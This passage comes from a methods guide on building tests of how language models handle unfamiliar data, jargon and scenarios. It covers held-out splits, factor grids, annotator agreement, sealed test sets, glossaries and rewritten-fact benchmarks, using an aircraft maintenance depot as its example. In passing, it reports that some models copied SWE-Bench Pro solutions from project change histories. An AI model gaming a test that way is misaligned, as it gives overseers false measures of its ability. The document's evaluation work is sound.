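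MAUVE, the researchers' measure of textual similarity, does little to predict this difference. On its scale from 0 to 1, where higher values mean more similar text, the average was 0.54 between periods and 0.61 between user groups. The study's design may partly explain the difference, since both models in the comparison over time trained on early requests, whereas the user-group models trained on entirely separate data. Heavy users also often sent variations on one template, so a model trained on the same group may have seen near copies of the test items. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping all records from one person, patient or aircraft on the same side of a split.

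Holding out records by date or source takes little work if both are already recorded reliably. The task and the organisation stay the same, but the mix of cases may change. A depot that services older aircraft might have harder faults as well as different abbreviations. A result from one held-out depot is also weak evidence about the others.

### Transforming familiar items

A transformation changes one feature of a familiar item and leaves the rest alone, producing a pair of items. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used this approach in one of its three out-of-distribution tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rewriting sentences from the film-review dataset SST in other styles, including Shakespearean English. The set contains 9,592 sentences, according to *aiXamine* (2025), a later collection of safety tests that reuses it. Some sentences have single words replaced, such as "do"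 with "doth", while others are full paraphrases.

In a second test, the researchers asked about events from after the models' training, for which "I do not know" could be the right answer. In the third, they placed examples from other styles or subjects in the prompt. GPT-4 handled the unfamiliar styles better than GPT-3.5 and more often admitted that it didn't know about recent events. GPT-4 did better with examples from a nearby subject and worse with examples from a distant one, while GPT-3.5 did worse with examples from any other subject.

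Transformed items are easy to produce in bulk, but they may not resemble anything a user would write. A fault report rewritten in Shakespearean English is unrealistic, and it may not even be out of distribution, because web training data probably includes plenty of Shakespeare. A careless paraphrase can also change the right answer. For an abbreviation test, someone who knows the trade should check that both versions mean the same thing.

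GLUE-X and the DecodingTrust style test are now mainly of historical interest because their items have been public since 2023 and the models they were built for are outdated. Newer tests rely more on material with known dates, real requests and items generated on demand. *ThinkBench* (2025), for example, generates altered versions of existing reasoning problems. For most models, the performance gap between original and altered problems was much smaller on a 2024 mathematics contest than on a collection of older contest problems, which suggests that the models had seen some of the older problems in training. A gap between original and altered items can therefore reflect memorization of the originals as well as the effect of the change.

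### Collecting fresh operational items

Recent inputs from the site have the most realistic mix of jargon, situations and layouts. They also take the most work to prepare, because experts have to write the answers and the organisation has to approve the use of its records. Several features change at once in real inputs, and rare cases where errors would be serious may be missing.

Real records also need work before they make fair questions. In *Separating signal from noise*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another software test, are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* attributes this to the use of real projects, which left some tasks too vague, too strict or misleading. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' change histories. A maintenance record can give away the answer in the same way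 if a later entry names the faulty part, so testers should cut each record off at the point where the model would receive it.

The choice between the designs depends on what the tester needs to know:

| Question | Most suitable design | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Which of several models deserves a closer look? | Paired existing datasets | Matching tasks and answer types |
| Will the system work at the next site, or next year? | Holding out by site, user or date | Reliable records of origin |
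| Does one particular feature cause errors? | Transformed items | An expert check that the answer still holds |
| How often does the system fail on current work? | Fresh operational items | Permission and expert time |

A tester can combine two of the designs by starting with a real fault report and asking a mechanic to rewrite it in full sentences with every term explained. The real report goes into the shifted set and the rewritten one into the reference set. Both versions describe the same fault, so the comparison is controlled, as it is with a transformation, and the unfamiliar version is one a user actually wrote.

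### Factors and levels

A *factor* is anything that may affect the result of a test, and its *levels* are the values it takes. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025), by a former chief evaluator at the US Army Evaluation Center, lists factors for testing systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. For jargon, it suggests four levels: a niche definition, a synonym, an acronym and a "contextual synonym", such as "a reg" for any regulation, policy or memo. Tables can be simple or complex, upright or sideways, with or without machine-readable text, and with or without discussion in the surrounding text, which alone gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds of table.

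Testers can hold a factor constant, vary it on purpose, or leave it uncontrolled and *tag* each item with its value. Tags might record a document's length, its date or its author's experience. An analyst can later use them to check whether, say, most of the errors came from poor scans. O'Brien recommends keeping the system fixed during a test and repeating the test after updates. Each item should start from a clean context, so that earlier questions can't influence later answers.

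Suppose the depot wants to test three factors with three levels each:

- Jargon: plain words, published abbreviations, local terms.
- Scenario: routine work, one fault, two interacting faults.
- Format: paragraph, table with headings, string of codes.

The full grid has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 cells. With 40 items in each cell, the experts would have to prepare 1,080 items. A fourth factor with three levels would raise the total to 81 cells and 3,240 items.

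Varying one property at a time requires far fewer cells than testing every combination. The baseline is routine work described in plain words in a paragraph, and each of the three factors has two other levels, which gives 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 cells. A difference between two of these cells has a clear cause if the items otherwise match. But this design can't detect failures that occur only when properties change together, such as when a model interprets a local term correctly in a sentence but misreads it in a string of codes.

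*Combinatorial testing* covers combinations without using the whole grid. In its simplest form, every level of one factor appears at least once with every level of each other factor. Nine cells are enough here:

| | Routine work | One fault | Two interacting faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain words | Paragraph | Table | Codes |
| Published abbreviations | Table | Codes | Paragraph |
| Local terms | Codes | Paragraph | Table |

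Each format appears once in every row and every column. The nine cells can reveal failures that involve two factors, but the cause isn't always clear, because changing jargon or scenario alone also changes the format. They also omit the hardest case, two interacting faults described in local terms as a string of codes. A reasonable compromise is to combine both plans, which share only the baseline cell, and add the hardest case. This takes 9 + 7 − 1 + 1 = 16 cells, or 640 items at 40 per cell. The number of items needed per cell depends on the smallest gap that matters.

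Changing the jargon or format usually doesn't change the right answer, so one case can supply several paired items. Changing the scenario changes the facts, so an expert has to work out the answer again.

### Permission, answers and agreement

Real records often contain personal or confidential information. WildChat's users consented to the use of their data in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. Employees and patients may never have agreed to anything similar, so the organisation needs to find out who can approve the use of their records. If the model runs on an outside company's servers, the approval should cover sending the records there. Removing names is rarely enough, because a job title and a date can identify someone in a small team. Replacements for sensitive details should keep the original format, because swapping every part number for the word "PART" would remove some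 of the unfamiliarity being tested.

Experts should write the answers before they see any model output, because it might influence them. At least two experts should answer each item independently. For GLUE-X, Yang, Zhang and colleagues generally used two annotators per item, set a minimum agreement level for each task based on its difficulty, and reported an average agreement score of 0.857.

Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

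κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two engineers each judge 90 of 100 aircraft fit to fly, and they agree on 90 of the 100. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. That is much less reassuring than 90%.

When experts disagree, they should discuss the reason before anyone changes the answer. The item may be unclear, one expert may have made a mistake, or the site may have no settled rule. If two answers are acceptable, the answer key should list both. The reference and shifted sets also need the same scoring method. As Zhao points out, the scoring rule and the judge help define a benchmark, so changing either can produce a score difference unrelated to the inputs. For tasks that require judgement, such as summaries, O'Brien recommends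 a jury of experts over another language model.

Some questions should have no answer in the document collection. O'Brien suggests listing topics that the collection doesn't cover and asking about them, to see whether the system invents an answer. Including obsolete or irrelevant documents makes the test harder. For example, an item might ask for the torque setting of a new pump when the collection contains only the manual for the old one. The system should respond that the setting is not known, and the expert has to confirm that no other document supplies it. A system that refuses everything would get all such items right, so each one should have an answerable partner, such as the same question with the new manual included.

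### Sealed sets, dated versions and defence guidance

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires an independent test set that shares no items with the training, validation or ordinary test data. Developers don't receive this set, and a trusted agent helps to maintain it. It has to represent operational conditions, include both familiar and out-of-distribution samples, and allow for erroneous inputs. It may contain real data, synthetic data or both.

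The manual requires testers to use realistic data and to evaluate the model as part of the whole system, including its users. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes operational testing as measuring whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system in its planned environment. By that standard, a set of questions prepared in an office can help testers prepare for an operational test but can't replace one. The manual also suggests checking whether the test data includes the combinations of features that occur in operations, which the grid above makes easy.

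However, the manual excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature, so its rules don't bind testers of language models. Other official guidance also leaves part of the work to the tester. For instance, Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) doesn't cover how evaluators should build their own evaluations.

A test set is harder to keep sealed when the model is hosted, because every test item reaches the provider's servers. One solution is to divide the set into batches, use one for each major test and keep the rest on a system the provider can't access. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a larger scheme in which NIST tests models on data they haven't been exposed to, beginning with models that handle images as well as text.

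A sealed set still goes out of date, so each item should carry the dates of its source and its answer, and each release of the set should have a version number. The manual expects the independent set to grow, but if new items are mixed with the old ones, a change in the score may come from the items rather than the model. It is safer to keep a fixed core for comparing versions of the system and to report a recent batch separately, since that batch better indicates performance on current work.

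### Checking the finished set

Before testing a model, testers should confirm that the shifted set differs from the reference set in the intended way. A measured difference means little without a baseline, because even two random samples from one source differ slightly. Seegmiller and Preum first compared random samples of WildChat with each other and got an average MAUVE score of 0.96. Against that baseline, the score of 0.54 between periods clearly indicates a shift. At a depot, testers can split the reference set at random several times, measure the difference between the halves, and check that the shifted set differs from the reference set by more than that.

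*Perplexity* measures how unexpected a text is to a model:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)),

where N is the number of tokens, the words or word fragments that the model reads. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. If it gives each one 1/50, the perplexity is 50. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity to estimate how far a statement lies from the training data, after checking the method on the OLMo models, whose training data is public. Seegmiller and Preum had less success with it. In their tests, perplexity differed little from the random baseline, possibly because the models had already seen so much text in pretraining.

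Neither measure is likely to detect an ordinary word with a local meaning, such as "Trademarks" in the distribution agreement. For shifts like this, someone who didn't write the items should read a sample of pairs and list every difference. If the shifted versions are also longer or leave out a necessary fact, the writers need to correct them.

The last check is whether competent staff can answer the items. Depot staff who didn't write them should answer a sample twice, first using only what the model will receive and then with their usual manuals and records. If they succeed only the second time, the model's input lacks information that the job requires. That may be a real fault in the system, but a model that reads better wouldn't fix it. If they fail both times, the items should go back to the writers before any model sees them. It also helps to give the local-jargon items to an experienced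 mechanic from another depot. If that mechanic gets them all right, the terms are probably not local.

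## Testing unfamiliar jargon

To measure how a model handles jargon, testers can collect and sort the terms, write short questions about each one, and score whether the model knows a term's meaning separately from whether it can use the term. They can then repeat the test with a glossary or another remedy to see how many of the errors go away.

### Collecting and sorting the terms

Listing a site's shifts already produces the terms and their frequency at the site and in public text. Terms that are common at the site but rare in public text, like AVSS in MedLingo, should get the most questions.

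Models' errors on unfamiliar terms depend on the type of term as well as its rarity. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models with Neologisms*, Zheng, Ritter and Xu (2024) collected 2,505 English words and phrases that emerged around 2020 to 2023 and built a test, NEO-BENCH, from them. Some were names for new things, such as "long covid". Others combined familiar parts, such as "doomscrolling", or gave an existing word a new sense, such as "ice" for parking a petrol car in an electric car's charging space. Models defined and translated the names for new things best, even though these had the highest perplexity, and did worst on existing words with new senses, which had the lowest.

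Abbreviations make a fourth type:

| Type | Example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| New term | The name of a pump introduced this year | The model doesn't know what it is |
| Newly coined word | "Doomscrolling" | A literal reading of the parts |
| Abbreviation with several expansions | EP in French railway documents | The wrong expansion |
| Common word with a local sense | "Serviceable" for parts awaiting paperwork | The everyday sense |

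The test also needs ordinary words in their ordinary senses, because errors on these show how many questions a model gets wrong for reasons other than jargon. Thirty terms of each type and 30 ordinary words make 150 terms. Each term has one question on meaning and one on use, for a total of 300 questions.

### Enough context, but not the answer

A question about a term needs enough context to show which meaning applies. Jia and colleagues list PAC as short for both "post anesthesia care" and "picture archiving communication", so a question that gives only the letters has no single right answer. Adding that the term appears in a recovery room note would make the meaning clear. Much more context than that may give the meaning away, and a correct answer would then show only that the model can read the surrounding text.

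*DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation* (Hribach, Mechhour and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry in a competition to work out what acronyms mean in French railway documents. Each item has a short passage containing one acronym, with between 2 and 13 possible expansions, and the system marks the ones that fit. The organisers supplied 492 training items and 519 test items, and 95 of the acronyms in the test set never appear in the training set. In 68 of the training items (13.8%), none of the options is right, which penalises a system that always picks one.

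The acronym EP can mean *embranchement particulier* (a private siding), *enquête publique* (a public inquiry) or *eaux pluviales* (rainwater), among other things. Hribach and colleagues print six training passages that contain it. Four look like lists of abbreviations, with "embranchement particulier" right after EP, so a program could find the answer by copying the next two words. One of those four seems to have a faulty answer key, because it marks every option as wrong, including the one spelled out in the passage. A fifth passage gives a speed limit for bridges between "EP La Vauvelle" and a second place on the line, so the reader needs to know what EP can stand for.

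The winning system reached an F1 score of 0.907, and the runner-up 0.881. F1 combines the share of chosen expansions that are right with the share of right expansions that the system chose, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the winning system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone scored 0.857 with one standard prompt and 0.894 when the system switched to a stricter prompt for unseen acronyms with similar-looking options. Combining several models raised the score to 0.907. It is hard to tell how well these scores reflect knowledge of railway acronyms without a count of how many of the competition's passages spell out the answer.

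Testers can check for leaked answers by replacing the jargon term with a blank and asking the question again. If a model still scores well above chance across the test set, it can work out answers from the passages or the options. Testers can find out which by running the questions again with the options but no passage.

### Scoring meaning and use separately

A model can correctly identify what a term refers to and still fail a task that depends on that meaning. In one part of NEO-BENCH, GPT-4 passed every check of its knowledge for 64 of 100 new words, including defining the word and choosing it to fill a gap. But it produced good translations of only 53% of the sentences containing those 64 words, and of about a third of the sentences containing the other 36.

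For NEO-BENCH, Zheng and colleagues took 100 English sentences that each contained a new word and wrote a second version of each with a common word instead. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and commercial translation services correctly translated 34% to 47% of the originals into Chinese, compared with 67% to 73% of the second versions. The common words fitted the sentences but weren't synonyms, so part of the difference may come from the change in meaning rather than the unfamiliar words. Most of the new words are probably in current models' training data, so NEO-BENCH is now mainly of historical interest, but the paired design works just as well with a site's own terms.

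Asking a model to use a term is a poor test of whether it understands the term if the task doesn't depend on the term's meaning. When Wu and Xiao added definitions to a public test of extracting clauses from contracts, scores changed by at most 0.3 points. A model can copy the right clause without knowing exactly what its terms cover. A better question presents a case where the term's local and everyday meanings lead to different answers.

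### One item in three versions

In an invented item for the maintenance depot, "serviceable" means that a part has passed its test but is still waiting for its release certificate. Elsewhere, a mechanic would probably assume a serviceable part is ready for use. Every version of the item starts with the same rule, "Fit no part until its release certificate has arrived", and ends with the same question, "Can the night shift fit this pump to aircraft 318 now? Give your reason."

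| Version | Text between the rule and the question |
|---|---|
| Plain | Aircraft 318 needs a hydraulic pump. The store has one. It has passed its test and is waiting for its release certificate. |
| Shorthand | A/C 318 req HYD PMP. 1 in store, serviceable. |
| Glossary | A/C 318 req HYD PMP. 1 in store, serviceable. *Glossary:* A/C = aircraft; req = requires; HYD PMP = hydraulic pump; serviceable = has passed its test and is waiting for its release certificate. |

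The right answer is no. A model that takes "serviceable" in its everyday sense will probably answer yes. This item needs a counterpart whose right answer is yes, to catch a model that always answers no. The counterpart could be the same note about a pump marked "cleared", the depot's word for a part whose certificate has arrived. The meaning question ("What is the status of a pump marked 'serviceable' at this depot?") goes in a separate session, so it can't prompt the model to think about the word.

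The shorthand version introduces both abbreviations and a local meaning of "serviceable". If models fail on it, a fourth version that spells out the abbreviations but keeps "serviceable" will show which of the two caused the errors.

No model can work out what the depot's shorthand means from the shorthand alone, so graders should record a request for clarification separately from a wrong answer. They should also record what the model does after noticing unknown terms. In Raghavan and colleagues' example, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the unknown terms in the "Create FZ for PO" email but still dismissed it.

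### Correct and falsified definitions

Another way to test a model's understanding of jargon is to show it a definition and ask whether it is right. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, did this with ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an international standard with 5,381 definitions. Most of the models caught subtle errors but also rejected the correct definitions. The researchers had expected models to overlook the errors and to accept nearly all of the correct definitions, which were probably in their training data.

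To falsify a definition, a program first tried deleting one phrase. For example, it removed "of a neural network" from the definition of "hyperparameter". If that didn't give a usable result, the program replaced key words with related ones. In the definition of "ontology", it changed "terms" to "relation" and "knowledge" to "aspects". Most replacements had a cosine similarity of 0.55 to 0.70 to the original word, because closer words were often synonyms and more distant ones were obviously wrong. The program also swapped some pairs directly, such as "source" and "target". Deletion produced 2,678 falsified definitions and replacement produced 1,940. Neither method worked on the other 763 definitions, so the researchers dropped them and kept 4,618 correct definitions and 4,618 falsified ones.

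They tested five models, one of them both with and without reasoning before the answer:

| Model | Correct definitions accepted (%) | Falsified definitions rejected (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 74.6 | 63.0 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8 | 94.4 | 66 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.2 | 96.1 | 65 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9 | 89.6 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2 | 92.1 | 57 |
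| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 16.3 | 96.2 | 56 |

A model that rejected every definition would score 0% on the correct ones and 100% on the falsified ones, for an average of 50%. GPT-5.2 without reasoning scored close to this. If the test had used only falsified definitions, it would have ranked first and looked like an expert, while Opus 4.6 would have ranked last. Using only correct definitions would have reversed those two positions and made most of the models seem barely to know the vocabulary. When the two rates are averaged, all six models did only slightly better than chance.

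Ejaz and colleagues also read 200 explanations from each configuration. When a model rejected a correct definition, it had usually invented a fault. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was the exception: its criticism was accurate in 62% of the sampled cases, but it required more precision than the standard does. Opus 4.6 tended to accept flawed definitions even after noting that something was missing. It rejected 83.2% of the definitions with replaced words but only 48.4% of those with a deleted phrase.

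These rates may understate the models' knowledge. The test used a single prompt, "Is this technical definition correct?", which doesn't specify how complete a definition must be. As printed, the prompt has a slot for the definition but none for the term, and without the term a model can hardly judge whether the definition fits. Deleting a phrase also doesn't always make a definition false. The entry for "standby redundancy" describes spare elements that stay inoperative until a failure occurs "in a primary element". Without those four words, the definition is less precise, but many engineers would probably still accept it.

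When a site builds its own test, it is safer to use equal numbers of correct and falsified definitions, show the term with each one, and tell the model what counts as an error. The site should report the results for correct and falsified definitions separately. An expert needs to confirm that each falsified definition is wrong.

### A general and a medical model

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, published in September 2026, compares two versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. One is a general model, and the other, UltraMedical, had further training on medical text. In the first task, the models saw a term in a clinical note and chose its definition from five options. In the second, they decided whether the term was jargon that a layperson probably wouldn't understand. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

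| Task | Items | General model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the definition | 1,495 | 76.1 (73.8–78.2) | 74.1 (71.8–76.3) |
| Identify jargon | 2,990 | 58.8 (57.0–60.6) | 53.1 (51.3–54.9) |

The intervals for the first task overlap, but the difference could still be real. Both models answered the same items, so a paired test would be more sensitive, but the paper reports one only for the second task. The 2-point difference also shrank to 0.3 points when the researchers removed the line telling the model that it was a clinical assistant.

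On the second task, the difference between the two models is unlikely to be due to chance. The general model was right on 368 items that the medical model got wrong, and wrong on 197 that the medical model got right (p < 0.001). But the models made opposite kinds of error. The medical model called ordinary words jargon in 367 of those 368 items, while the general model called jargon ordinary in 196 of the 197. As a result, the medical model led by 13 points on the jargon half of the test and trailed by more than 24 on the other half.

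The answer key for this task is also questionable. All the terms came from a dataset in which experts had marked words that would be hard for readers with no more than a seventh-grade education. The researchers then moved a term to the non-jargon half if its medical definition scored as similar to an everyday one on an automatic measure. Some of the medical model's apparent errors may therefore match the experts' original judgement.

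The study covers only two small models from one family. The researchers could not separate the effect of medical training in general from that of UltraMedical's data and method, and their attempts to train a controlled version produced unreliable models. The results are a good reason to test a specialised model before buying it, especially as the medical model was also more overconfident, but they don't show that medical training harms a model's grasp of jargon.

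### What a glossary recovers

The simplest remedy is to put definitions in the prompt. Strong models are good at following them. In 1,244 questions that gave a familiar word a new meaning, GPT-6-astra applied the stated meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%, although DeepSeek V4.1 Flash managed only 63.0%. Wu and Xiao ran these questions as a check before measuring what definitions add on material with local terms:

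| Questions and model | Text added | Accuracy before and after (%) | Errors fixed | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up vocabulary, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Original definition | 69.9 → 96.6 | 209 | 6 |
| Made-up vocabulary, DeepSeek V4 Flash | The model's own explanation of the term | 69.9 → 70.8 | 86 | 79 |
| Reddit communities' terms, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Original glossary entry | 65.7 → 93.2 | 243 | 9 |
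| Commercial contracts, GPT-5.6-terra | Definition extracted from the contract | 78.7 → 84.0 | 163 | 83 |

On the made-up vocabulary, the original definition removed nearly all the errors. The model's own explanation, written without seeing the source, introduced almost as many errors as it fixed, so asking a model to define its terms before it answers is no substitute for a glossary. An explanation that a model wrote from the source did almost as well as the original definition (94.9%), but on the Reddit questions, entries rewritten this way caused 58 new errors, compared with 9 for the original entries. The Reddit comparison is biased somewhat toward the original entries because the question writer had seen them.

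Contracts are closer to most working documents, and 157 of the 320 errors on them remained even with the definition. Some definitions refer to another part of the document, and one question depended on a redacted exhibit. Faulty questions probably account for other errors. A model wrote the questions and answers. One of the researchers reviewed 27 items from across the study, chosen mainly because two checking models had disagreed about them, and found 14 invalid or unsupported by the source. That sample can't be used to estimate an error rate for the whole set, but it shows why experts should check the items before anyone draws conclusions about the glossary.

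The railway system's prompts also included lists of known expansions drawn from public glossaries, SNCF documents and the training set. Hribach and colleagues credit these lists with part of the improvement, but they report no run without them, so the lists' contribution is unknown.

### When the glossary is wrong or incomplete

A model that reliably follows definitions will probably follow wrong ones too. If the depot's glossary still has last year's entry, "serviceable = ready to fit", a model that trusts it will approve the pump. The plain glossary version of the item can't reveal this risk. Testers need to run it under several conditions:

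- No glossary.
- A correct glossary.
- A glossary without the entry that matters.
- A glossary with an outdated or wrong entry for the term.
- A correct glossary with many irrelevant entries.

If the glossary entry is wrong and the input contains evidence that conflicts with it, such as a pump tag marked "certificate pending", the most useful response is usually to point out the conflict. Without such evidence, a wrong answer should be attributed to the glossary rather than the model. If the entry is missing, the test shows whether the model asks about the term or assumes the everyday meaning.

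Irrelevant glossary entries matter in a test because a model may force them into its answer. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes training a translation model to use a customer's glossary. The developers realised that a model could do well on their examples by copying every entry into the translation, so for half of the documents, they added glossary entries for related words that did not occur in the text. A test glossary that contains only the terms in the question has the same weakness, and it also points the model to the words that matter.

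### Looking up definitions

A large glossary may not fit in every prompt, so many systems retrieve only the entries or passages that seem relevant. Retrieval can miss the right entry, and the best setup in Wu and Xiao's contract experiments found the relevant definition only 44% of the time. If retrieval succeeded at that rate on both easy and hard questions, definitions would have fixed about 72 of GPT-5.6-terra's 320 errors and added about 37 new ones.

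A search needs to interpret the question correctly before it can find the right document. *Golden-Retriever* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the "PUC architecture" of memory chips. An ordinary retrieval system took PUC to mean "Process-Unit-Controller" instead of "Peripheral Under Cell". In the paper's system, a language model lists the unfamiliar terms in the question and identifies its subject area. Ordinary code then finds the terms in a dictionary, and the system adds the definitions to the question before it searches for documents.

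They tested it on 58 multiple-choice questions from training material for new engineers. Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 21.2 correct answers alone, 27.0 with ordinary retrieval and 38.0 with the new system. Two other models also improved. The system also added model-written summaries to the document collection, so the gain doesn't come from the dictionary alone. On one ten-question quiz, ordinary retrieval lowered Llama 3's score from 3.6 to 2.0, while the new system raised it to 6.0.

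A model also has to detect a term before looking it up. *ACE-ICD* (2025) reports that the smallest model tested, with 1 billion parameters, found 84.5% of the acronyms in clinical text and the largest found 90.5%. The models differed far more in expanding the acronyms. The 1-billion-parameter model expanded 18.8% correctly, and the 70-billion-parameter model expanded 60.8%. A small model can therefore flag most abbreviations to be looked up in a dictionary, even if it can't expand them itself.

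Common words with local senses, such as "serviceable", are harder to flag because they don't look like jargon, but a program can find them by matching the text against the glossary's list of terms. An and colleagues decided against exact matching because it misses misspelled terms and terms that aren't in the dictionary yet. A system can combine exact matching with their method, and each would catch some of what the other misses. If their system can't find a term, it tells the user that it can't answer and suggests checking the spelling or asking the dictionary's manager to add an entry. They don't report how well this works, but a tester can find out by removing a few entries and counting how often the system gives this response.

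### Further training

Further training can help a model with a whole field's vocabulary. *SALUTE* is one of the more detailed examples because it tested each stage separately. Park and colleagues set aside 1,200 passages from military doctrine and defence news, and a model turned them into 8,163 questions. GPT-5 filtered these down to 2,638 open questions and 973 multiple-choice questions. Five practitioners from a defence company checked a random sample of 400 and judged all of them acceptable, although a question could fail one of the criteria and still pass.

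The scores below are for versions of one model with 8 billion parameters. A second language model graded the open-ended answers from 0 to 100.

| Training | Multiple choice (%) | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.0 | 56.0 |
| More pretraining, on defence documents | 78.5 | 60.7 |
| Practice on questions and instructions only | 80.3 | 62.1 |
| Both | 85.1 | 63.5 |
| Both, plus training on preferred answers | 86.0 | 64.5 |

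The 14-point gain on multiple-choice questions is relative to a base model, which hasn't been trained to follow instructions. The chat version of the same model scored 77.3%, so an organisation already using it would gain 8.7 points. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the question style, because the same process generated the training and test questions. After specialisation, the average score on the five general tests given to both the starting and final models fell only slightly, from 64.0 to 63.4.

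*SALUTE* tests knowledge of doctrine and events together with terminology, and has no plain-language versions of its questions. It can show that a model has improved on defence material, but not how much of the improvement comes from understanding the terms. A site that trains its own model can measure this directly by writing each question in both plain language and shorthand, and keeping some terms out of the training data. Holding back documents isn't enough, because the same terms will usually appear in other documents. If the model improves only on the terms it was trained on, the depot will still need a glossary for new terms.

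## Testing unfamiliar scenarios

A model can interpret every word of a request correctly and still fail because the situation is new to it. Some tests for this rewrite the facts, so that a model has to apply ordinary reasoning to unfamiliar people, dates and quantities. Others change the environment, so that an agent has to reach an ordinary goal with tools that no longer behave as expected. Rewritten facts are all included in the model's input, but the agent isn't told what has changed and has to find out while it works.

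### Familiar reasoning about invented facts

For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) collected the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme and Toyota, and wrote 12 questions about each, for 1,200 tasks in total. They made ten fictitious versions of every document by replacing its names, numbers and dates. Answering a question takes the same steps in every version, but only the real document contains facts that a model has probably seen in training.

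Replacing names and numbers at random would produce nonsense, so each document has its own set of rules. If the original reports fourteen casualties, nine of them injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Events keep their order, a group described in the plural has at least two members, and new values stay close enough to the old ones to avoid implausible results, such as a person living to 800. A place and the word for its inhabitants change together. A solver picks numbers that satisfy all the rules, and the researchers searched Wikipedia and the web to confirm that the invented names don't exist.

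Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the rules, questions and answers, and 15 people checked them. Almost half of the question-answer pairs needed human correction, and the process took about 200 hours, or two hours per document. Anyone rewriting a site's documents this way should expect similar effort.

Some questions ask for a fact stated in the text, while others require arithmetic, reasoning about dates or another kind of inference. Replacing the facts changes the right answer to some questions but not to others, and some questions ask for information that the document doesn't contain. The table shows five of the nine models tested, with gaps and losses in percentage points:

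| Model | Accuracy, real facts (%) | Accuracy, invented facts (%) | Gap, all questions | Loss on reasoning questions whose answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67 | 92.30 | 3.37 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75 | 88.80 | 2.95 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 87.25 | 85.91 | 1.34 | 6.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92 | 75.61 | 5.31 | 8.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.25 | 66.42 | 2.83 | 7.8 |

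Across all nine models, the overall loss ranged from 1.3 to 5.3 points. The loss was largest, between 6.5 and 8.1 points, on reasoning questions whose answers depend on the replaced facts. The study's headline figure of 15.7 points is about twice the typical loss on these questions. It comes from one model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on one type of question, and has a 95% confidence interval of 6.5 to 24.8 points.

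A gap of a few percentage points can still matter for a strong model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 4.3% of questions wrong with real facts and 7.7% with invented ones, a 78% increase in its error rate.

More reasoning did not close the gap between scores on questions about real facts and scores on their fictitious versions. OLMo-3-7B-Think, which reasons at length before answering, beat OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by 15.0 points on reasoning questions about real facts, but by only 12.6 points on the fictitious versions. GPT-OSS-20B's gap was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at high effort.

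Tighidet and colleagues tested whether the loss occurs because models recall the real answer instead of working it out from the text. Among failed reasoning questions about fictitious documents, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, matched the right answer for the real document. Familiar facts evidently help in some other way, which the study does not identify.

### Familiar problems with one detail changed

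The researchers also tried replacing only some of the names and numbers. Accuracy fell until about half had been replaced, then partly recovered as more were. A half-familiar document seems harder than an entirely invented one, perhaps because the text conflicts with what the model learned in training about the remaining real names. Workplace documents are often half-familiar, such as a standard procedure with one altered condition.

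*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 149 altered versions of 25 well-known riddles and logic problems. Each version was recognisable but had a different answer. The paper describes the models' scores on the originals as near-perfect. On the altered versions, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 58.4%, while GPT-4o scored 29.5%. In many of the errors, the model confidently gave the standard solution to the original puzzle. The models date from October 2024 to May 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

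Some of the altered puzzles are also questionable. In a familiar riddle, a man calls his dog from across a river, and the dog arrives dry without using the bridge because the river is frozen. The altered version takes place on a hot day in heavy rain, and the dog crosses "without getting a single fur wet". In the multiple-choice form, the model must choose whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. The new wording rules out the old answer but also adds a second trick, so a model could fail the puzzle for reasons other than recalling the original riddle.

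The two studies seem to disagree about how often models repeat a memorised answer, but their designs probably explain much of the difference. An altered riddle keeps most of its original wording, which strongly suggests the stock solution, whereas a fully rewritten Wikipedia document has none of the original names. This is a reason for workplace tests to include both cases that look routine except for one decisive fact and cases that are entirely new.

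### Breaking an assumption behind a successful run

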